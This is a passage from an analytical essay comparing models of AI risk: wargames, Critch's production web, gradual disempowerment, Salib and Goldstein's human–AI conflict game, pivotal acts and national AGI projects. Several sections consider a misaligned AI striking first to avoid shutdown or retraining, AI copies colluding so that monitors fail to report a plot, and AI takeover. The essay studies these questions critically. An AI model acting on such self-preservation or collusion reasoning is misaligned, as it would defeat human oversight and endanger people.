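The game theorists may not have used game theory. Five economics students rated the experts' explanations of their first set of forecasts for signs that they had applied it, and the average score was 2.2 out of 10. Green concedes there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model, so he arguably tested game theorists rather than game theory. Armstrong answers that the practical question is whether it helps to ask leading game theorists for predictions. But these were busy academics giving a stranger 40 unpaid minutes, so their forecasts are poor evidence of how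 well a team would do after months of work on a model.

The studies also come from a very small group of researchers. Armstrong (2001) had already reported in *Role Playing* that role-players were right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided judges in 16% of 172, but Green reused much of this data, so his first study was only partly a new test. Armstrong also told Green before the reviews came in that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept his paper if he answered the reviewers' concerns reasonably, and then wrote a favourable commentary on it. To his credit, Armstrong invited believers in game theory to repeat the experiments and asked game theorists to suggest conflicts that would suit their methods better, but none did. By 2005 Green had found nobody outside the pair who had compared the methods.

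### Intelligence Rising

Nobody can score a forecast of the race to transformative AI yet, but people have played out the race in games many times. In *Intelligence Rising*, two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. All the teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others chose, and a facilitator decides what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

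Companies usually raced. They stressed safety when they talked to governments and often neglected it in their own research. Teams spied on each other constantly, and blocs formed along national lines. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Cooperation usually needed a government to step in, for example by nationalising a company, and teams often broke agreements drafted in a hurry near the end. The best endings came when players recognised the danger early, built up trust over years and agreed on strict verification. The facilitators came to think that a good ending often requires an agreement that protects each government's autonomy, a condition that someone planning for humanity as one actor could easily overlook.

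These patterns are plausible, but some follow from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually acted late. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together in the final turn, but playing in turns may exaggerate ties. Each government or company is also still played by a single team, usually two or three people with a shared goal.

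The facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. A roll of the dice usually settled whether the AI was safe and how the story ended, so the share of games that ended in disaster does not estimate the chance of disaster. The game's main purpose is teaching, and it is better for finding moves that planners had not thought of than for estimating how likely those moves are. Scenario writers use tabletop exercises in much the same way, as AI 2040's Plan A did.

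### Language models as players

A game with human experts takes hours and is hard to repeat. Language models can play the same game hundreds of times, with one rule changed each time. This would make it much easier to see which results depend on the rules, but it is useful only if the models behave like the people they replace.

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the humans broadly agreed, but they differed in many of the actions they chose. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. These models are now several generations old, but the failure matters here because a simulation whose players all act alike effectively has only one actor.

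In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In nearly all of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Real leaders have been through several nuclear crises since 1945, including the Cuban missile crisis, without using any nuclear weapons. The difference could mean that the models are more aggressive than people, that the simulated crises were harsher than the real ones, or that the real leaders were lucky.

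Past conflicts are a flawed test for language models, because a model has probably read how the Cuban missile crisis ended, for example. Green excluded forecasts from people who correctly identified a conflict, but a model may recognise one even with the names changed. A cleaner test would have models play the parties to an ongoing negotiation, record the result, and compare it with what the negotiators eventually sign.

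## The production web: harm that no single actor chooses

In *Intelligence Rising*, the companies usually raced, whoever was playing them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that much of the danger from AI similarly doesn't depend on who the actors are. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI technology wipes out humanity although no person, company or machine is the main cause. Many people in these stories see humanity losing control, but none of them is in a position to stop the process, as humanity would if it were a single decision-maker.

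### How the companies leave people behind

In the main story, competing technology companies sell office assistant software that studies a firm's accounts, messages and working habits and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and eventually replaces some chief executives.

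The most automated firms negotiate faster than the rest and increasingly trade with each other. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a network that can run with nothing from outside. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies replace their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

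By now each company is roughly trying to produce as much as it can. People get plenty of cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they would have audited. Lawsuits don't help, because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers, who are doing very well. The companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' sites are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. Production continues and uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

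Critch then changes who does what, but the ending is always the same. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. In a much faster version, trading software builds free houses and gives homeowners cars so that they won't support regulation.

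### An outcome that doesn't depend on who is responsible

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers when somebody interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic because the result doesn't depend on which actor fills each role. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert that friend alone.

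Competition drives the production web by rewarding whoever automates fastest. If a government shut down the most reckless company, its customers would move to the next one. If a laboratory fixed one misaligned system (one that pursues goals its users don't share), every other company would still face the same pressure to automate. Critch therefore wants both to make each system safer and to reduce that pressure, for instance through new ways for companies to make and keep agreements. For the same reason, he is wary of plans for one project to save everyone. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly as he recommends, since it made CFCs a bad business for any company in any member country.

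Critch's retellings don't show whether a process really is agent-agnostic, because he wrote all the endings himself. In his "flash war", two countries each promise to annihilate the other if their sensors detect an attack, and one day a sensor malfunctions. In one version a computer retaliates automatically, in the other human operators retaliate as instructed, and everyone dies in both. But it can matter a great deal who fills a role. Kennedy, for example, overruled the plan to retaliate for the U-2 shot down over Cuba.

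### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their users want), replied that the companies in the story must already be badly misaligned. Suppose each company's AI serves its shareholders. It will still automate everything, join the network and produce as efficiently as possible, because that makes the shareholders rich. Competition can explain this production, but it doesn't explain what happens to the proceeds. At some point in the story, a company has to use its resources against its shareholders' interests, and Christiano wanted to know when and why.

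He made the same argument about each later stage. If oxygen or food ran short, an AI working for people who need them would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. If the AI could see that all the companies were heading for disaster, it would explain this to its board and ask for help avoiding it. Humans already trade and compete with each other, and he saw no reason why the result would be worse if aligned AI systems did it for them.

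One possible answer is that companies that spend anything on people will lose out to companies that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. He estimated that if everybody else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, your wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so you keep 69% of your original share. Taxes typically redistribute more than this loss from people who save a lot to people who save less.

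Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that governments could step in. A few great powers control much of the world's economy, and they regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than the threat of extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders of these powers would know that they were about to die along with everyone else, and they would be few enough to make a deal. Shulman conceded that this might not hold if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

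### Critch's answers

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a board at first meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that it will then serve the board less well, but the board accepts this because rival companies have done the same. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree, partly because of antitrust law. Small imperfections then compound. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), though this assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way.

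To Christiano, an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment, not a borderline case that only appears when companies interact.

The two men were also counting different costs. Christiano counted the cost of keeping people safe and comfortable, which is tiny in a very rich economy, while Critch counted the cost of consulting them, which could be much larger. Suppose a company that consults its board grows by 50% a year while its rivals grow by 100%. If they all start at the same size, after ten years the company is about one eighteenth the size of each rival. But it loses this growth only if its AI needs frequent checking, so the loss depends on how well the AI is aligned.

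Critch also argued that it is easier to cooperate on simple goals than on complicated ones. Two countries may struggle to agree on how to protect human values, while the parts of each country that care only about production cooperate easily and gradually take over. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that an American widget maker would lose business if it gave its secrets to Chinese rivals, and that if it sold them for a good price, it would be serving America's interests anyway. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but this doesn't explain why the owners would lose control of the monopolies.

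Christiano and Critch agreed that better alignment and better cooperation would both help, but disagreed about whether aligned AI systems would work out the necessary agreements themselves. Christiano thought they largely could. Critch expected companies to deploy AI as soon as it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, which might be well before it was reliable enough for the world as a whole. He put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at most around 3%. These figures are his own judgements, not results from a model.

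Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as written. Critch says early on that the companies' true objectives are opaque and come from training for productive business, so the story contains misaligned systems long before oxygen runs short. But the objection doesn't justify going back to a single-actor model. Shulman himself thought competition was the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. A single owner of all the companies could keep the board meetings without losing business to a rival.

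### States and culture

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI becomes better at these things, people gradually lose influence without anyone having to seize power from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that, on this account, incentives could pull the economy, the state and culture away from human preferences independently of one another.

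This is harder to answer with Christiano's objection. An AI that faithfully serves shareholders does nothing for people who own no shares, and one that faithfully serves a government may help that government ignore its citizens. A government that is funded by taxes on automated companies and relies on automated forces has little to fear from a strike or a mutiny. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that people who lose economic leverage also lose political and social influence.

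Competition also makes it hard to turn back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that replace managers with AI because they would otherwise lose money, and governments that keep automated weapons because an army without them would be outmatched. The more people depend on such systems for their livelihoods, the more disruptive it is to switch them off. The process may begin before AI can replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first lose work to teams of humans and AI assistants, which could outcompete them by being more efficient, even if what the teams produced reflected human values less well.

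*Memetic Capture* (2026) starts the process with culture, because people form their values through it and then use those values to govern the state and the economy. In its account, a culture shaped by AI worsens politics, which worsens regulation, which speeds up AI adoption. As evidence that this is already happening, it argues that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites is from 2014, too early to support claims about what social media has done since. Each link from culture to regulation also needs its own evidence.

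One reply is that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners don't work, but they vote and own property, and politicians court them. Kulveit's side can answer that working people staff the courts, police forces and armies that protect those votes and that property. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a different hope, that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger gives up control of the plane and still decides where to go, but only while the airline has a reason to take passengers there.

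*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions these gradual scenarios' shared assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The scenarios also describe political and economic systems eroding and a growing risk of collapse. Yet those systems build the chip factories and power stations that AI needs, so a collapse, though itself a disaster, might halt AI progress too.

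Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's. A single decision-maker could adopt all three at once. A country that adopted them alone might lose business to countries that didn't, as the strict regulators do in Critch's story.

### Humanity against AI

Other writers describe the danger as a contest with humanity on one side and AI on the other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn it into a game with two players. The AI is misaligned and about as capable as people, so either side could win a fight. For humans, "attacking" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The human payoff comes first:

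| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does (1,000 instead of 0, or 5,000 instead of 3,000), so both attack and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. The exact numbers are invented, but Salib and Goldstein defend their ranking. Today the law treats an AI as its owner's property, and the owner will want to replace a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first.

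Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might not prevent the fight. Suppose T is the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent. The AI will fight unless the right is worth more than 1,000 to it. If that value comes out of what humans could otherwise take, humans keep less than T − 1,000. They need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so both conditions can hold only if T is above 4,000. If T is 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right can solve it.

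Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack, which is worth 5,000. Peaceful trade becomes an equilibrium, although mutual attack remains one too. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people, such as the lower level of Hindu-Muslim conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trading with each other.

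The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein expect that including it would generally just mean more trades, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. To reach 5,000, the trades would have to be larger or lose value more slowly.

Each side also has to trust the other. If lasting trade is worth C and the other side will keep the peace with probability p, trading is better than attacking when

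pC > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1,000/(C − 4,000).

At C = 5,001 each side has to be 99.9% sure of the other. At C = 6,000, 50% is enough.

### Dividing the human side

If humanity is a single player, the AI depends on one promise. Suppose instead that twenty companies own AI systems, each has a 5% chance of breaking its promise, and the police and the army will back any company that does. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all twenty keep their promises is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. When C is 6,000, an AI should trade with a single humanity that is 95% reliable but attack these twenty companies, even though each company is also 95% reliable.

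Companies also have worse incentives than humanity would have as a single actor. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, while other people bear most of the risk that the system retaliates. Suppose a shutdown is worth 100 to the company and carries a 5% chance of retaliation that would do 10,000 in damage to the world. The expected damage is 500, which is more than the benefit, so humanity would leave the system running while it looked for a safer way. A company that bears 1% of the damage expects to lose only 5, so it goes ahead with the shutdown.

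Rivalry between people can also make a fight with an AI less likely. A state that shuts down its best AI may fall behind another state, so attacking a peaceful AI might be worth only 2,500 to it, less than the 3,000 it gets from leaving the AI alone. Peace still isn't an equilibrium if the AI would get 5,000 by attacking. But if the AI depends on that state's data centres, and so would also get only 2,500 by attacking, peace becomes an equilibrium. When the AI finds somewhere else to run, its payoff from attacking returns to 5,000 and peace is no longer an equilibrium.

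War could also break out between sides that each include both people and AI systems. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups of people each had a perfectly aligned AI, the two AIs would also be in conflict. The two-player game between humans and AI leaves out this kind of war.

### Would many AI systems act as one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks superintelligent AI systems would behave like a single player. He imagines twenty of them, with different goals, existing alongside humanity. To make a deal, each has to know that the others will keep it. The systems might be able to find this out by examining each other's code. Humans cannot reason reliably about such code, so they could neither check these deals nor take part in them. Yudkowsky concludes that the twenty would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

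The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI systems could become powerful but doubts that they would naturally unite against people. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had compared humans facing AI to horses facing humans, who were much better at working together than horses were. Hanson answered that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. Each AI will begin with an owner, customers and a place in human institutions, and may have more in common with its owner and customers than with a rival company's AI.

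Kokotajlo replied by imagining an island, Atlantis, whose people hire European workers from 1500 onwards but refuse to learn European ideas. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders should have been frightened from the start, even though every European arrived as a servant or a trader. He also points out that European powers divided up other continents while fighting each other, so rivals can exclude a weaker party without being friends. The example shows that the islanders get little protection from the newcomers starting out as servants. It is weaker evidence that the newcomers would unite, because Kokotajlo chose ones who already shared an origin and a reason to see the islanders as outsiders.

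Matthew Barnett objects that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he expects humans to hand over control when AI is only modestly better. Before that, people would see AI systems gradually forming larger blocs, and could pull back if the dangers grew too great. Even powerful systems would usually do better by trading and obeying the law than by fighting. A critic replied that gradual improvement doesn't prevent AI systems from eventually acting as one. That is true, but Barnett's claim is about what happens while humans are still in charge.

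Barnett's argument is weaker where it says that humans "could pull back", because this treats humanity as a single actor. In Critch's story, people also notice the danger, but each company or country keeps going because the others do. Gradual change gives people a warning, but they still have to agree on what to do about it.

Yudkowsky's argument is about systems with different goals, but it is easier to see how copies of one system might act together. Salib and Goldstein think the first artificial general intelligence could count as a single player even if it ran as millions of copies, provided that they had identical goals and could coordinate. The copies might not need a leader, because each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. But they would have different users, instructions and information, so shared training doesn't guarantee shared goals.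 Salib and Goldstein warn that contract rights might no longer keep the peace if copies could coordinate easily. The law may be unable to punish a million AIs that break their contracts together, even though it can punish one that acts alone.

If AI systems do act as one, a many-actor model is dangerously optimistic. Suppose a company uses five AI systems to watch a sixth, and each has a 50% chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, like the US Navy's Polaris teams, the chance that at least one reports it is about 97%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 50%, and the other four add nothing. If they side with the plotter, the chance is zero. Using systems from different developers should help, unless those systems can make the kind of deal Yudkowsky describes. The company therefore has to test whether its monitors will report on each other before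 it treats them as five separate checks.

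## One project acting for the whole world: pivotal acts and a single national programme

If rival companies and countries keep racing because each expects the others to carry on, one remedy is to make a single actor strong enough to stop them all. In one version, this actor is the first developer to build a powerful AI that it can control, and in another it is the United States government. These are among the most centralised solutions proposed for AI, since they don't need the other actors to agree.

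### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls what the first developer should do a "pivotal act". His strict definition covers anything that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but most of the discussion is about one kind of act, in which the developer uses its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He says that he doesn't recommend this, and that he chose it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

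Yudkowsky's 2022 argument starts from the number of actors. Chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the large developers held back, smaller ones would get there later. A careful developer that builds a safe AI and does nothing more with it therefore protects nobody, because a careless one will catch up. A weak AI would be safe but couldn't stop the others, and any AI that could stop them would be dangerous unless its developer could control it. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to build a strong AI, control it, and use it to stop the other developers while few of them have one.

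A delay of, say, six years counts as a pivotal act only if somebody has a plan that would make the world safe in that time.

Yudkowsky describes the danger with a many-actor model, in which half a dozen developers have no stable agreement between them. But his solution assumes a single actor, "the first developer", who makes a plan, keeps it quiet and carries it out.

### Staff and rivals

Critch challenges that assumption in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). A company that plans a pivotal act has to hire people who will tolerate hacking competitors, destroying their hardware or threatening them until they close. As the company grows, its staff know each other less well. Some leave for other companies, and new recruits who question the plan come under suspicion. If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them. In a second post,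 *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the chief executive should be nervous too, because people who are willing to attack other companies for the greater good might steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their own company.

The plan would also be hard to hide. If 200 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret that year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Rivals who find out will expect the winner to destroy their work, and may fear for their lives if the attack goes wrong, so they will race harder and take more risks. In the two-team race model, this amounts to greater enmity, which makes a disaster more likely even if nobody carries out the act.

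The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, suggests that Critch is right about leaks but may exaggerate the risk of refusal. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. But nearly everyone on the project kept working, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. AI companies may be less disciplined. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days because most of the staff threatened to leave.

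For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme. It had so few at first that an attack might have failed, whereas an AI capable of a pivotal act could by definition stop rival programmes. Still, anyone who had predicted that the United States would use force to keep its lead would have been wrong.

### A process spread over many institutions

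Critch agrees with much of Yudkowsky's argument. He accepts that a careless project could kill everyone if the world lets it continue, and he wants humanity to have some way of shutting down computers in an emergency. But he objects to AI developers planning to carry out such a shutdown themselves. He suggests they could instead show influential outsiders what their systems can do, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

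Critch calls the result a "pivotal outcome" and the route to it a "pivotal process". His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that appear to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the devices and installed them on their own territory. The change could then happen gradually, and nobody would have reason to fear that a single laboratory was about to change the whole world by force. Critch admits that this would take a lot of coordination, and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

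Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. Another reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China. A third pointed out that the detector would need regular updates to catch new kinds of AI, and that these updates would give a rogue AI a way to tamper with it. Critch had also written that "humanity" should develop the emergency devices, to which one commenter objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Critch's wording brings back the single actor he was criticising.

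These are good questions, but most of them apply to pivotal acts too. To burn every GPU, somebody would have to find them all, including those in countries that would fight back. The act looks simpler because its defenders leave these problems to the AI.

Nate Soares, a long-time colleague of Yudkowsky's, says he would prefer a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration to take charge. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it, and he expects a committee would do it badly. He wants those people to end the immediate danger and then, rather than decide humanity's future themselves, hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He thinks fixing today's values for ever would be as tragic as if the Romans had fixed theirs. He expects them to hand over power partly because the alignment researchers he knows already want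 to.

This is the weakest part of his case, because a board, an investor or a government could take control from the researchers before they act. One defender of pivotal acts imagined Demis Hassabis forming a closed team within Google DeepMind, or making an emergency pact with Singapore. A reader replied that larger governments would be tempted to seize both the AI and the team.

Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, would happily choose a process if it were the most likely to work. He also suggests a gentler act, in which an AI helps to build fast-running simulations of the brains of the world's best thinkers. Thousands of copies could then watch AI projects everywhere and step in only where necessary. He objects to treating pivotal acts as villainous, because people will then be unprepared if one turns out to be needed. He also warns that harm may be likely to follow a plan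 even when the plan itself is unlikely to cause it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty, and the lack of testing did more damage than faulty tests would have. Similarly, each extra institution that has to approve a careful project gives careless ones more time to catch up.

Jan Kulveit thinks the idea of a pivotal act makes people look for heroic solutions and overlook small changes that add up. He argues that a nuclear power station is safe because of many layers of protection, even though a heroic team of firefighters might occasionally save one. Bensinger doubts there will be time for small changes to add up, because he expects somebody to destroy the world within a few years of the first general AI unless something stops them.

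They disagree largely about what happens if nobody acts. Suppose a pivotal act has a 20% chance of leaving the world safe if it stays secret and a 10% chance if rivals find out. With the 13% chance of secrecy above, the overall chance is about 11%. Planning the act is then worthwhile only if the alternative has more than an 89% chance of ending in disaster. Yudkowsky thinks it does, so Critch's points about leaks and rivals would not change his mind. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 50% should prefer even a vague process to a pivotal act.

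### The government version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the government to step in before any company gets that far. He forecast in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* (June 2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

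Aschenbrenner expects the US government to be slow to act on AI and then to move suddenly, rather than plan wisely. He recalls that after Einstein warned the president about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and that an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He compares the sudden move he expects to March 2020, when the country shut down and Congress spent more than 10% of GDP on the pandemic.

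In December 2026 the leading American companies are still separate and competing, though the forecast has two years left. It will be hard to score because Aschenbrenner says the project might be a nationalised laboratory, a joint venture, or a set of defence contracts like Boeing's, and some of these would be much smaller changes than others.

He gives stronger reasons for wanting the project than for expecting it. He argues that startups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that if they race each other, none of them can risk using up its lead on safety work. He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. In his view, a government has courts, a legislature, and generals who can refuse illegal orders, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

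So Aschenbrenner trusts the government partly because it isn't a single actor. The people whose possible refusal made a pivotal act unreliable for Critch are a safeguard for Aschenbrenner. But generals can stop a coup because a coup needs soldiers. A few hundred researchers with an AI to do the rest of the work would need far fewer people to obey them. That would make the project more like the single actor in the model, and therefore more dangerous.

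### Whether to merge the Western projects

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares one Western project with several. Merging would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow separate companies down. Competition also has some safety advantages, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

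A single national project could lengthen or shorten America's lead over China. Suppose America is 24 months from AGI and China is 36. If pooling its chips gets America there in 18 months and China doesn't speed up, the lead grows from 12 months to 18, and America can spend the extra time on safety. If China responds with a project of its own and gets there in 28 months, the lead shrinks to 10. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project down. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

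The effect on security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and would get more help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

Forethought tentatively thinks that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It would be easier to train an AI that was secretly loyal to a few people, because there would be no rival companies with staff who could understand what the AI was doing and had a reason to expose misconduct. People outside the project would also have worse access to advanced AI, because no competitor would be trying to sell it to them. The government could require the project to share its models and accept outside oversight, but it could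 later drop these rules, whereas companies with competitors have to keep selling to survive.

This conclusion depends partly on how likely one thinks an AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from this at under 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Anyone who thinks the chance is much higher may accept more concentrated power in return for a slower race.

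Forethought also denies that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government can work closely with several contractors, as it does in defence, which is fairly close to the looser versions of what Aschenbrenner predicts. Forethought thinks the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could be limited to training the base model and testing its safety, and be required to share the model with companies that would adapt and sell it.

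### How other countries would respond

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for a national project and argue that these assumptions count against it. Supporters assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat even a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. In that case, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. America could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand superintelligence, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The first contradicts the case for racing, the second is unlikely with a project of this size, and the third means America might lose.

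If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up. A national project would therefore gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, they would have the means to dominate their own country as well as its enemies. A project with a 70% chance of avoiding each of these dangers (war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home) would have only a 34% chance of avoiding all three.

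Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would rather hold back together. But they treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive, and the third danger undermines that assumption. If success would put the project's leaders in charge of the country, those leaders may want to go ahead even though the country would be better off without the project. Checking that states are keeping an agreement may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but in Aschenbrenner's scenario the project grows out of companies that already sell their models to the public.

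A government could start a war over superintelligence because of a mistaken belief about it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. A government that feared otherwise might still attack first in a crisis. Rendall and his co-authors also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing.

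### One superintelligence or several

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice, without anyone planning it. The case for a single national project therefore depends partly on whether a unipolar outcome would be safer than a multipolar one.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several superintelligences would probably be safer than one. They call the question of which outcome to expect the "polarity problem". Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If only one survives, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are a great many, about 10% of them will be aligned, and these may be able to protect people by forming alliances, as small states do.

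Whether this is better depends on how many friendly systems humanity needs. With 20 systems, each independently having a 10% chance of being aligned, the chances are:

| What humanity needs | One system | Twenty systems |
|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned | 10% | 88% |
| At least a fifth aligned | 10% | 13% |
| At least a quarter aligned | 10% | 4% |
| All aligned | 10% | Almost 0% |

Yudkowsky's view corresponds to the bottom row, because he thinks a single dangerous system is enough to kill everyone. The top row applies if one friendly system can defend people against all the others. The figures for twenty systems assume that developers succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same training methods.

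Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, wants to move the world towards the top row by making defence easier. She argues that people often prefer a single controlled project without examining its risks closely. At the extreme, one authority would keep the peace through constant surveillance, with no backup if it failed. Her model for an alternative is seL4, the secure core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't gain control of the rest. She also hopes that personal AI agents will find and negotiate agreements that people would otherwise miss, making a central authority less necessary. But better software wouldn't stop a misaligned AI from making a biological weapon, so different threats may belong in different rows of the table.

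Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask which outcome is more likely. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. Call the attack time A, the defence time D and the second AI's lag L. The first AI ends up alone if

A < L + D.

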